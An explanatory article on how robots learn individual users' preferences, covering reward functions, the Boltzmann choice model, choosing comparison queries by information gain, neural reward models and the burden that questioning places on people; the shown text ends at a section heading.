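# Explicit preference queries and implicit preference learning in robotics

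## How a robot represents a person's preferences

Preference learning in robotics studies how a robot can learn the way a particular person wants a task done. It matters most in places such as kitchens, hospital wards and workshops, where robots work alongside people who are not robot experts, because a robot can complete every task there and still do it in a way its user dislikes. The robot can ask about preferences, usually by showing the person two behaviours and having them pick one; infer preferences from what the person already does; or observe first and ask only if it is still unsure. These methods share most of their components: a numerical representation of the person's preferences and a rule for updating the numbers when the person does something.

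### From an instruction to a reward function

The instruction "carry the mug to the desk" specifies where the mug should end up but almost nothing else. The robot must still choose a route, a speed and a height above the table. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm bringing a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table, and distinguishes two complaints a person might have. The arm may tilt the mug so far that the coffee will spill, which is a failure at the task, or it may carry the mug higher above the table than the person likes. Only the second complaint concerns a preference, meaning how a person wants a task done beyond whether it gets done. Someone else might not mind the height, and the same person might feel differently on another day.

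A robot usually represents a person's preferences as a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and plans its actions to get the highest score. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes how hard it is to write this rule by hand for complex tasks and environments. A single hand-written rule also would not fit every user, so researchers mostly try to learn the rule from people.

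The standard recipe is weights times features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that may matter to the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm carrying a coffee cup and give it four task-relevant features: horizontal distance to a laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to a human, and how upright the cup stays. A trajectory is one complete course of robot behaviour, as a sequence of states and actions. The robot measures each feature at every state, adds the measurements up along the trajectory, multiplies each total by a weight, and sums the results:

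R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ₁(ξ) is the total of the first feature along it, and w₁ is that feature's weight. The features are the same for everyone, and only the weights differ between people. A large positive weight on laptop distance means the person wants the cup kept well away from the laptop, and a weight of zero means they don't care. Learning a preference therefore means estimating the weights. An advantage over memorising a path the person liked is that weights carry over to new situations. Losey and colleagues point out that if a robot learns from a correction to move closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table.

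Some researchers represent the task and the person's preferences as separate reward terms. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people assemble pizzas with a robot and scored behaviour as a goal reward plus a multiple of a preference reward. Their reasons for separating the two are that failing to work towards the goal is worse than violating a preference, and that the goal is public knowledge while the preferences are not. The robot knows the goal reward from the start and only has to learn the preference weights.

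A weighted sum can be too simple even for ordinary cases. In one scenario from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot should avoid the laptop when it carries an open cup but not when it carries a closed one. No fixed weight on laptop distance can express that, so the robot needs a feature that takes the cup into account. The sum also can't include anything missing from the feature list. Designers can write the list by hand, have the robot learn features, or extract them from a language model given a description of the task. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a method that learns a mapping directly from states to rewards, without a feature list. The linear form is less flexible, but a person can read it, which is why Candon and colleagues keep it.

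### A mug, a laptop and two hypotheses

Suppose a robot has to carry a mug across a desk where a laptop stands open, and it is unsure whether its user wants it to keep clear of the laptop or to be quick. It has two routes. The detour stays 30 cm from the laptop on average and takes 8 seconds. The direct route stays 10 cm away on average and takes 6 seconds. (The numbers are invented, and averages in place of totals keep the arithmetic small.)

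Under the hypothesis "keep clear", the user's reward rises by 1 for every 10 cm of clearance and time has no weight, so the detour scores 3 and the direct route scores 1. Under "be quick", the reward falls by 1 for every second and clearance has no weight, so the detour scores −8 and the direct route scores −6. The two hypotheses rank the routes in opposite orders, with a gap of 2 units of reward in each case.

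Real users often care about both things to some degree. Working systems therefore distribute probability over many possible sets of weights, typically represented by samples, but two hypotheses are enough to show the mechanism.

### What one choice is worth

Now the robot sees the user choose the detour. If people always picked the option they liked best, this would settle the matter. They don't, so researchers need a model that leaves room for error. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

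P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The rationality parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person becomes nearly certain to pick the best option. In the limit, each choice acts as a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as every option the person passed over.

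The Boltzmann model is widely used in psychology and economics, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives an argument for it. The paper considers a person who settles for "good enough", meaning that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann model has the maximum entropy, which means it makes the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

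Bayes' rule turns the choice into a belief. In its odds form, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that each hypothesis gave to what happened. Take β = 1 and even prior odds:

- Under "keep clear", the probability of choosing the detour is e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88.
- Under "be quick", it is e⁻⁸ ÷ (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.12.
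- The ratio is e², so the odds shift by a factor of about 7.4 in favour of "keep clear".

The robot's probability for "keep clear" has risen from 50% to 88%. A second choice of the same kind would raise it to about 98%, and a contrary second choice would return it to 50%.

These figures depend heavily on β. The same choice would have shifted the odds by a factor of only 2.7 if the robot had assumed β = 0.5, and by a factor of about 400 if it had assumed β = 3. A robot that overestimates its user's consistency can become almost certain of the wrong preferences after one mistaken choice. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

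One β per person may also be too coarse. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright while demonstrating how to carry it, and whose path passes a laptop at a different distance each time. This person may be indifferent to the laptop, or may care about it but have had no attention to spare. The paper gives each feature its own β to capture the difference, but a feature's β and weight enter the model only as a product, and either one near zero produces the same scattered distances. The robot therefore cannot distinguish indifference from inattention using demonstrations of this kind, however many it collects, so it has a strong reason to ask.

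### Questions, volunteered feedback and implicit feedback

A robot can come by evidence of a person's choices in three ways, and the literature often runs them together.

The robot can ask the person a preference query, typically which of two trajectories is better. In the example, it would show the person the detour and the direct route. Bıyık contrasts this with a demonstration, in which the robot is passive while the person steers it through a trajectory from scratch. With a query, the robot chooses what to show, so it can calculate beforehand which pair of trajectories it is likely to learn the most from.

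A person can also volunteer explicit feedback, a signal given to teach the robot, without being asked. In the pizza study by Candon and colleagues, participants could press a button at any point to mark the robot's behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and the robot never asked them anything. This avoids interrupting people, but they have to remember to press the button. The meaning of the signal also depends on who chooses when it is given. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down from someone who seldom gives one probably reflects a stronger opinion than the same response to a direct request.

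Implicit feedback is evidence about a person's preferences from behaviour that was not meant to teach the robot. For example, a user might carry their own mug to the desk and take it around the laptop. In household examples from Metz and colleagues, someone grimaces at a robot that is cleaning badly, or cleans the same thing again by hand once the robot has finished. Giving this feedback takes no extra effort, but nobody has told the robot what the behaviour means, so it has to interpret it.

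### Reading everything as a choice

The update above needs only a set of options and the one the person chose. Jeon and colleagues proposed that nearly all the evidence in this field can be described this way, an idea they call reward-rational choice. To interpret a piece of behaviour, the designer specifies the options the person was choosing among and a "grounding", which translates each option into robot trajectories so that the reward function can score it. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of the person's choice under each candidate reward function, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which candidate is correct.

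| What the person does | Options | What the choice is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a comparison | The two trajectories on show | The chosen trajectory scores higher than the other |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The demonstrated trajectory scores at least as high as the alternatives |
| Corrects the arm with a push | Every displacement the person could have given the arm at that moment | The trajectory bent by this push scores at least as high as those bent by other pushes |
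| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Stopping here scores higher than finishing the planned trajectory |

Grounding is trivial for comparisons and demonstrations because the options are already trajectories. A push is only a displacement at one instant, so the robot smoothly bends its planned route to pass through the new point, keeping the start and end fixed, and treats the bent route as the person's choice. When a person switches the robot off, the robot treats the choice as its motion up to that moment, followed by staying still for the remaining time. If the user switches it off as the mug nears the laptop, the robot can infer that this user would rather have the mug stop partway than continue along the planned route.

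The option set also limits what a robot can learn from an observation. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot should reach a goal and stay off a rug. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal gives the robot information about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives information about both, because the person could have shown a path that doesn't reach the goal. A correction, like the comparison, gives no information about the goal, because every corrected path ends there. Similarly, if the robot holds the mug at the same angle on the detour and the direct route, it can't learn how upright the user wants the mug from any number of comparisons between the two.

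Because every kind of evidence has the same form, a robot can combine it all. If the observations are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities, each calculated with its own β. Suppose the user answers the comparison in favour of the detour, which contributes a factor of 7.4, and later carries their own mug round the laptop. The robot assumes, as Candon and colleagues do in their pizza task, that one set of weights governs both the person's actions and the ones they want from the robot. It treats the walk as weaker evidence than the answer and assigns the walk a β of 0.25. With the same 2-unit difference in reward, the walk contributes a factor of about 1.6, and the odds for "keep clear" rise to roughly 12 to 1.

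The weak point is the option set, which nobody states for most behaviour. If a chair was blocking the direct route, the detour was the user's only option. Both hypotheses then give the detour a probability of 1, so the robot should not update. A robot that didn't notice the chair would still apply its factor of 1.6. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who guesses the options wrongly may get a worse estimate of the reward. The choice of options can also be subjective. Jeon and colleagues treat a person's disapproval of a robot as a choice of the behaviour that person had expected instead, whereas Candon and colleagues treat pressing "unacceptable" as a choice of any other action open to the robot at the time.

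### Where explicit shades into implicit

The word "implicit" is ambiguous here. In the title of Jeon and colleagues' paper, it means that the person never sees the set of options laid out, not that the person didn't intend to teach. A demonstration, for example, is explicit feedback because the person intends to teach, even though its option set is implicit.

Other researchers classify signals by how much decoding they need. Metz and colleagues call a button or a slider explicit because a robot can use its value directly, and they call gestures and natural language implicit because a model must first interpret them. By this criterion, the remark "I was not satisfied with the behavior" is implicit, although the speaker plainly means to inform the robot. Classifying signals by intent also makes buttons explicit and grimaces implicit, but it makes this remark explicit. The amount of decoding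 matters to the engineer who builds the system, but intent is a better guide to how much effort teaching takes a person, because only deliberate teaching takes effort.

Pushes are the main case in which intent is hard to judge. Losey and colleagues argue that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, and that the force is therefore evidence about the objective. Conventional controllers instead treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then resumes its plan once the person lets go. A user who pushes the arm away from the laptop may only want to protect the laptop now, without thinking about the next trip. If the user knows that the robot learns from pushes, the same push may well be meant to teach the robot. A single push can also combine intended and unintended corrections, because pushing an arm with many joints rarely changes only what the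 person wants changed. For example, a user who means to change the arm's distance from the laptop may also tilt the mug. Losey and colleagues call it unintended learning when the robot learns from the tilt. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, classify corrections by form, calling it implicit to push a robot into position and explicit to specify a better action.

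The distinction between feedback a robot asks for and feedback a person volunteers is also not always clear-cut. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, describes an experiment in which a robot played the video game Space Invaders with a person and reminded them aloud to give feedback on its play. The robot asked for feedback but did not present a particular pair of behaviours to compare.

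## Why robot learning relies on asking people to compare behaviours

The most direct way for a robot to learn whether its user wants a mug kept clear of a laptop is to show the user two routes, one that passes close to the laptop and one that doesn't, and ask which is better. Defenders of this method argue that almost anyone can say which of two routes they prefer, while the alternatives (writing the reward function by hand, demonstrating the task, or rating behaviour with numbers) often fail on real robots.

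### The case for asking

Demonstrations are often hard to give. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks that people struggle to demonstrate, such as moving an arm with many joints or performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Someone who steers such an arm with a joystick may move it along a jerky path only because the controls are awkward. A robot that treats the path as deliberate will infer that the person likes jerky paths.

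Demonstrations can misrepresent what people want even when the controls are easy to use. Most adults can drive well enough to demonstrate it, but *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research showing that people tend to want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned from their demonstrations, however skilled, would therefore tend to drive less timidly than they want.

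People can rate a robot's behaviour without controlling it with a joystick, but they need a scale. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) argue in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that people cannot reliably assign a value to a single robot trajectory. A person may struggle to decide whether a detour deserves 6 or 8 out of 10, and after choosing 6 may want to change it on seeing a worse route. To compare two routes, they only need to know which one they like more.

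An answer to a comparison is also unusually easy to interpret, because the robot picked both options and doesn't have to guess what the user was choosing between. If the user prefers a detour shown on the screen, for example, the reason can't be a chair that the robot failed to notice.

Finally, the robot can ask people to compare behaviours that nobody would demonstrate. Biyik and colleagues point out that a robot can learn the true reward from comparisons between bad trajectories alone, as long as the pairs cover the features well. For example, two clumsy ways of carrying a mug can still differ in how close they come to the laptop, so a person's preference between them can help the robot learn how much that distance matters.

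However, each answer carries little information, at most one bit when there are two options. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls learning from comparisons alone very inefficient, because the robot has to work out a continuous, high-dimensional function from binary answers. Most research on preference queries is therefore about choosing the right question.

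### Choosing a question, step by step

The usual procedure assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. In the version by Biyik and colleagues, it runs as follows:

1. The robot generates candidate pairs. It simulates random actions to build a pool of 500,000 pairs, and both trajectories in a pair begin from the same state so that a person can compare them. For each pair it stores only the difference in features, because the answer depends on nothing else.
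2. It represents its belief about the person as 1,000 samples, each a complete set of weights. The samples have a maximum length of 1, since doubling every weight would not change which trajectory the person prefers.
3. It scores the candidate pairs by how much an answer should teach it.
4. It shows the person the best pair and records the answer.
5. It updates the belief with Bayes' rule, draws new samples and returns to step 3. When the questions end, it uses the average of the sampled weights as its estimate.

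The robot plans only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Methods differ mainly in the scoring rule they use in step 3.

### Why two identical routes can score well

Sadigh and colleagues chose the pair that removes the most "volume" from the space of possible weights. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the score of a pair A, B as

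volume removed = min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

P(A | w) is the Boltzmann probability that a person with weights w picks A, and E is the average over the robot's current belief about w. Each candidate set of weights holds some share of that belief. When the person picks A, the robot shrinks each share by multiplying it by P(A | w), and the total loss is the volume removed. The minimum scores the question by the answer that removes less volume, so a high score means that the robot removes a lot of volume whichever route the person picks.

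Choosing the question that removes the most volume would be a sensible way to halve the remaining possibilities each time if people never made mistakes, but it can fail when their answers are noisy. If the robot shows the same detour twice, the person picks each copy with probability ½ whatever they want, so the share of every possibility shrinks by half. By the formula, this removes half the volume, which is the maximum, but the robot learns nothing because the shares keep the same proportions.

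Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical trajectories is always an optimal query under volume removal. They explain that the method worked in earlier experiments because the search usually stopped at a different, locally optimal pair before finding an identical one. But nearly identical pairs remain a problem in practice. In their example, a user's favourite speed is known only to be between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, because the question splits the range evenly, but hardly anyone could answer it.

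### Scoring questions by information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring a question by its information gain, the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an answer with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's weights, which reflects how much the person wavers. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the robot can't predict.

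In the mug example, suppose the two kinds of user are equally likely, and each gets 2 more units of reward from their preferred route than from the other. The robot can't predict the answer, so the first term is 1 bit. A user of either kind picks their preferred route 88% of the time, so 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain even if the robot knew which kind of user it had. Subtracting this from the first term gives a gain of about 0.47 bits.

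The robot could also take two other routes. A wide detour stays 50 cm from the laptop and takes 10 seconds. Compared with the direct route, it is 4 units better under "keep clear" and 4 units worse under "be quick". A slow pass stays 10 cm from the laptop and takes 12 seconds, so both kinds of user would prefer the original detour.

| Pair on show | Chance that the user picks the route they prefer | Volume removed (maximum 0.5) | Information gain |
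|---|---|---|---|
| The detour, twice | No difference to detect | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Detour or direct route | 88% | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |
| Wide detour or direct route | 98% | 0.5 | 0.87 bits |
| Detour or slow pass | 88% or 98% | 0.07 | 0.03 bits |

Volume removal gives the top three pairs the same score, although one of them is useless. Information gain ranks them correctly, and the pair that is easiest for the user to compare is also the most informative for the robot. Ease alone isn't enough, though. The user can easily answer the question about the slow pass, but the robot can already predict the answer.

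Bıyık and colleagues show that a robot that picks each question for its information gain, looking only one question ahead, is guaranteed to collect at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence of questions if it asks about three times as many. This guarantee assumes a finite pool of questions and ignores sampling error. It also depends on each answer adding less information the more the robot already knows.

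All of this assumes, as the Boltzmann model does, that a question is easy when the options differ greatly in reward. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also become unreliable when two options are too different, because they lose any common ground for comparison. In their response model, answers get noisier as the options move further from what the person wants, so the best pairs are a moderate distance apart. In their simulations, including one of tuning a mobile robot's controller, questions chosen this way led to better estimates than random ones. They assume this effect on people, though, and their experiments don't measure it. If they are right, the wide detour may be a worse question than the table suggests.

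### What happened when people answered

*Asking Easy Questions* tested the two scoring rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a mobile base with one arm) reaching among obstacles. Each task used 100 simulated people, each with a random set of weights. After every question, the researchers measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. The test was favourable because the simulated people made errors in exactly the way the robot assumed.

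Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each scoring rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also saw significantly fewer pairs of behaviours that they could not tell apart.

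At the end of the driving and tossing sessions, participants compared a trajectory based on each learned reward, and they significantly preferred the one from information gain. So the easier questions produced a better result after 15 answers. However, participants had first ranked the features by importance, a step the researchers added to make their answers more consistent. A user who has never thought about laptop clearance may well answer less consistently. The final comparison also shows only which scoring rule was better, and gives little evidence of whether 15 answers are enough to satisfy someone.

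### Batches: more questions, less waiting

The user has to wait while the robot chooses a good question. After every answer, the robot must sample a new belief and search for a new pair of behaviours. In simulations by Bıyık and Sadigh, this took 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task. Participants in the study by Palan and colleagues complained that a similar system was slow.

Bıyık and Sadigh reduced the average time per question to between 4 and 6 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time. In the newer experiments by Bıyık and colleagues, the time fell from between 36 and 146 seconds to about 3 seconds.

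The drawback of batching is that the robot chooses all ten questions with the same belief. By the fourth question it has three answers, but it can't use them until the batch ends. It also can't simply take the ten highest-scoring pairs, since these are often near-copies, and ten versions of "detour or direct route?" provide little more information than one. It can't check every combination to find the best one either, because there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten pairs from a shortlist of 200.

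Researchers use shortcuts instead. In one called successive elimination, the robot finds the two most similar pairs of behaviours on the shortlist, drops the less informative pair, and repeats until ten remain. Another uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that makes sets of near-copies unlikely. Biyik and colleagues compared these and several other shortcuts on 100 simulated users per task. The determinantal method learned fastest in four of the five tasks, and successive elimination did in the fifth.

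In Bıyık and Sadigh's simplest simulation, the robot learned more per answer by asking one question at a time than by asking in batches, as expected. In two more complicated tasks, it learned more per answer from batches. This is probably because the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of trajectories and got stuck on poor questions, while the batch methods picked from a ready-made pool. Because the experiments changed both the batching and the source of the questions, some of the improvement may come from the pool. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the different sources of questions could bias the computing times.

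Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions for each of two tasks, driving and tossing, each described by four features. Judging by the resulting behaviour, about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tossing. The learned weights reflected real differences between participants, who disagreed about which basket the robot should aim for. One participant would rather hit the other car than leave the road.

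### When a weighted sum can't express the preference

Everything so far assumes that the designer has chosen suitable features and that the person's reward is a weighted sum of them. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues designed an experiment where this assumption fails. A Fetch robot played a version of mini-golf with eight targets, and each participant privately gave every target a different score. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot, and these were also the two features. A weighted sum of them can give higher rewards to faster shots or to shots further left, but it can never give the highest reward to a medium speed, so the shot with the highest reward is always near an edge of the range.

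The researchers replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. They assumed that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards, so if the user likes one shot, the robot raises its reward estimate for similar shots and barely changes it for very different ones. The reward can have peaks anywhere, and the robot can still calculate the information gain of each question.

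Ten people took part, and each answered 15 questions for each of three methods. The robot then predicted their answers to five further questions. The Gaussian process predicted 74% correctly with well-chosen questions and 62% with random ones. The weighted sum also predicted 62% correctly. Participants rated the robot's final shot on a nine-point scale, and the average was 6.9 for the Gaussian process with well-chosen questions, 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions and 3.4 for the weighted sum. The percentages are rough because there were only 50 test answers in total. The weighted sum's low rating is expected from the geometry, since the method did well only when a person's favourite target lay near an edge.

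This flexibility is a disadvantage when the robot doesn't need it. A follow-up, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), includes a simulated swimming robot with ten features. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the Gaussian process still performed worse than the simpler model after 200 questions. With more features, there is a wider range of behaviours to learn about, and each answer only informs the robot about behaviours similar to the ones compared.

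The follow-up also distinguishes learning the whole reward function from finding the best trajectory for one fixed situation. Learning the whole function uses some questions to compare bad trajectories with each other. A robot that needs only the best trajectory can instead include the one it currently rates highest in every pair. In the driving and swimming simulations, this found good trajectories sooner, though in driving, learning the whole function worked better once the robot had enough answers.

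### How many answers neural reward models need

A neural network can learn a reward directly from states and actions, without a feature list. The best-known early example is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. A person compares short clips of behaviour, a network learns to score the preferred clips higher, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to behave in ways that increase the score. Developers later used the same basic method to train large language models.

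The network is trained with the usual objective. It adds up its predicted rewards over each clip, converts the two totals into a Boltzmann probability, and adjusts itself to make the person's actual answers more probable. But it needs more answers. Bıyık and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neural reward models typically need tens of thousands of queries.

Recent work in robotics uses fewer comparisons, but still far more than are needed to learn a weighted sum. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) follows a common schedule for simulated manipulation, with 50 comparisons after every 5,000 training steps and 5,000 comparisons over a full run. Other budgets in the paper range from 100 to 5,000, depending on the method and the task. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) instead uses fixed datasets in which experts had labelled 100 or 500 pairs.

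| Reward model | Task | Who answered | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 4 features (Bıyık and Sadigh) | Simulated driving and tossing | Ordinary users | About 70 and 100 per person |
| Gaussian process, 2 features (Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) | Mini-golf with a real robot | Ordinary users | 15 per person |
| Models trained on fixed datasets (*Similarity as Reward Alignment*) | Simulated walking, hand and kitchen tasks | Experts | 100 or 500 |
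| Neural networks (Cao and colleagues) | Simulated manipulation | A script | 100 to 5,000 |
| Neural network plus a hand-written reward (Cao and colleagues) | Opening a simulated window | Five volunteers | 400 |

These counts are not directly comparable, and the column on who answered matters as much as the numbers. In most neural-reward experiments, the "person" is a script that reads the true reward and reports which clip scored higher. At ten seconds per answer, 5,000 comparisons would take a human almost 14 hours. Cao and colleagues also trained policies for a real robot arm, but they trained them in simulation and again used a script to provide the labels.

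The one experiment with human answers is more realistic but still lenient. Its five volunteers pressed an arrow key to choose between two animations, with each clip's cumulative reward shown on screen as a reference. With 400 answers, a standard neural method performed poorly, while a version that started from a rough hand-written reward learned faster. Starting from such a reward is one way to ask fewer questions. The scripts and the volunteers were both teaching the robot to do the task at all, so most of the large counts in the table don't measure how many answers a robot needs to learn how one person likes a window opened.

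Scripts also hide how fragile the training can be. Cao and colleagues corrupted some of the labels for a simulated button-pressing task. A standard method succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in about 2% when 15% were wrong. In the mug example, a user choosing between the detour and the direct route errs 12% of the time, which falls between those two error rates. The argument that an answer has a clear meaning therefore holds only if the robot allows for mistakes, which can still do harm even with a few thousand labels.

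### Why flexibility costs answers

A rough count of bits explains part of the gap. There are four feature weights, but their overall scale doesn't matter, so only three numbers are unknown. Placing each in one of ten equal intervals takes about 10 bits. That requires at least ten perfect answers at one bit each, or about 21 answers if each provides 0.47 bits, as in the original mug question. Real sessions take longer because each question provides less information as the robot becomes more certain of the weights.

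The reward network in *Residual Reward Models* is far larger. The connections from one hidden layer to the next alone contain more than 65,000 adjustable numbers. Even 5,000 perfect answers supply at most 5,000 bits, far too few to determine them all. But training doesn't have to reach one exact setting, because many settings rank trajectories in the same way. Training therefore takes fewer answers than the parameter count suggests, though the number of answers stays high for other reasons.

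Each answer generalises further when the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer. If one feature is clearance from laptops, a single answer about it changes the score of every trajectory that passes any laptop. A network that takes only positions and joint angles as input has to learn the concept of clearance from examples. Until it does, an answer about one desk may do little to improve its scores for the next.

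As the robot improves, it also reaches states that the earlier clips didn't cover, where the network's scores are unreliable. Reinforcement learning trains the robot towards high-scoring behaviour whether or not the scores are correct. New comparisons throughout training, such as the 50 after every 5,000 steps, let the person correct these scores.

Choosing good questions also becomes harder with a neural model. A thousand samples can represent a belief about four weights reasonably well, but not a belief about tens of thousands of weights. The 2023 paper on Gaussian processes argues that so many parameters can make active question selection impractical or cancel its advantage. A neural model, which needs more answers, can therefore lose much of the benefit of well-chosen questions.

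### Comparisons without questions

Since people can't answer thousands of questions for every task, many researchers now get comparisons from other sources. *PRIMT* (2025) uses a language model and a vision-language model (one that also interprets images) to label pairs of trajectories. Compared with human experts on 200 pairs from a button-pressing task, the vision-language model was generally more accurate when the two trajectories looked more different. *Robometer* (2026) trains a single reward model for many robots and tasks, using comparisons between trajectories. It was evaluated on 500 pairs from each test dataset, and on pairs whose trajectories differed in quality, its accuracy was 27% higher than that of a method that prompts GPT-5-mini.

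Vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, show the same shift. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) trains such a model on ranked trajectories. The paper lists several sources of rankings in earlier robotics work: human preferences, teacher models, cost functions that score the trajectories, and the order of frames in a video, on the assumption that later frames show more progress.

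*PreferenceFlow* (2026) learns preferences from moments when a person takes over from the robot, without asking any questions. Its model first learns each task from 50 expert demonstrations. The system then cuts each later takeover into overlapping ten-step windows, pairs each window with what the robot would have done from the same starting state, and labels the person's version as better. A 30-step takeover yields 21 pairs, but they overlap so much that they carry far less information than answers to 21 separate questions.

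In these systems, the number of comparisons gives almost no indication of how many questions a person answered. That is an advantage if the goal is a robot that can open any window. It is a serious limitation for learning personal preferences, because a cost function or the order of frames in a video can't show whether a particular user wants the mug kept away from the laptop. A takeover by the user can show this, but the robot then has to infer the preference from behaviour again.

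## What answering a robot's questions costs people

Answering questions about their own preferences takes people time and attention, but published descriptions of how much effort it requires vary widely. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) reports a common belief that comparisons take little effort. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) states that comparing every pair of options causes substantial physical and mental fatigue in people with severe motor impairments. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the burden has several parts and depends heavily on how many questions the robot asks and whom it asks.

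### The parts of the burden and how researchers measure them

| Part of the burden | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | A count from the robot's log | How hard each question was |
| Time per question | Seconds from the question to the answer | Waiting while the robot picks the next question |
| Mental effort | Questionnaire ratings, or reaction time on a second task | Effort that builds up over days |
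| Physical effort | A questionnaire rating | Tiredness in one hand or arm |
| Interruption | Extra questionnaire items, or questions the person ignores | Harm to the task the person was doing |

The amount of feedback people give is easier to record than their mental load or the timing of their feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to a robot. It cites eight that recorded how much feedback people gave, five that measured mental load and one that looked at the timing of feedback.

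The standard questionnaire for workload is NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of a graphics interface, uses a version in which each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five and the result is the plain average of the six. The original procedure also weights the scales. People see all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload.

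Most researchers skip the weighting. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) compared versions of the questionnaire and found that the full one slightly increased people's workload, mainly because the procedure frustrated them and not because it took longer. The weighting is a short series of pairwise comparisons, so this is limited evidence that comparisons can annoy people even when they take little time.

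NASA-TLX workload scores are hard to compare across studies because researchers adapt the scales. The questionnaire also has no scale for interruption. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching household robots about their own belongings, uses a 1-to-7 scale for all six dimensions and adds three items on interruption.

Ratings depend on how well people judge their own effort. Giving people a second task avoids this problem. Koppol and colleagues had participants press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink while they answered the main question. If the main question takes more of a person's attention, they should take longer to notice the color change.

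Dropout and error rates are behavioral measures of burden. People who feel overburdened by the questions may stop early, skip some or answer carelessly. Errors are hard to count, though, because there is no known correct answer to check a stated preference against. Researchers often have to rely on weaker signs, such as how confident people feel or how often they can't tell two options apart.

### Forty-one comparisons in half an hour

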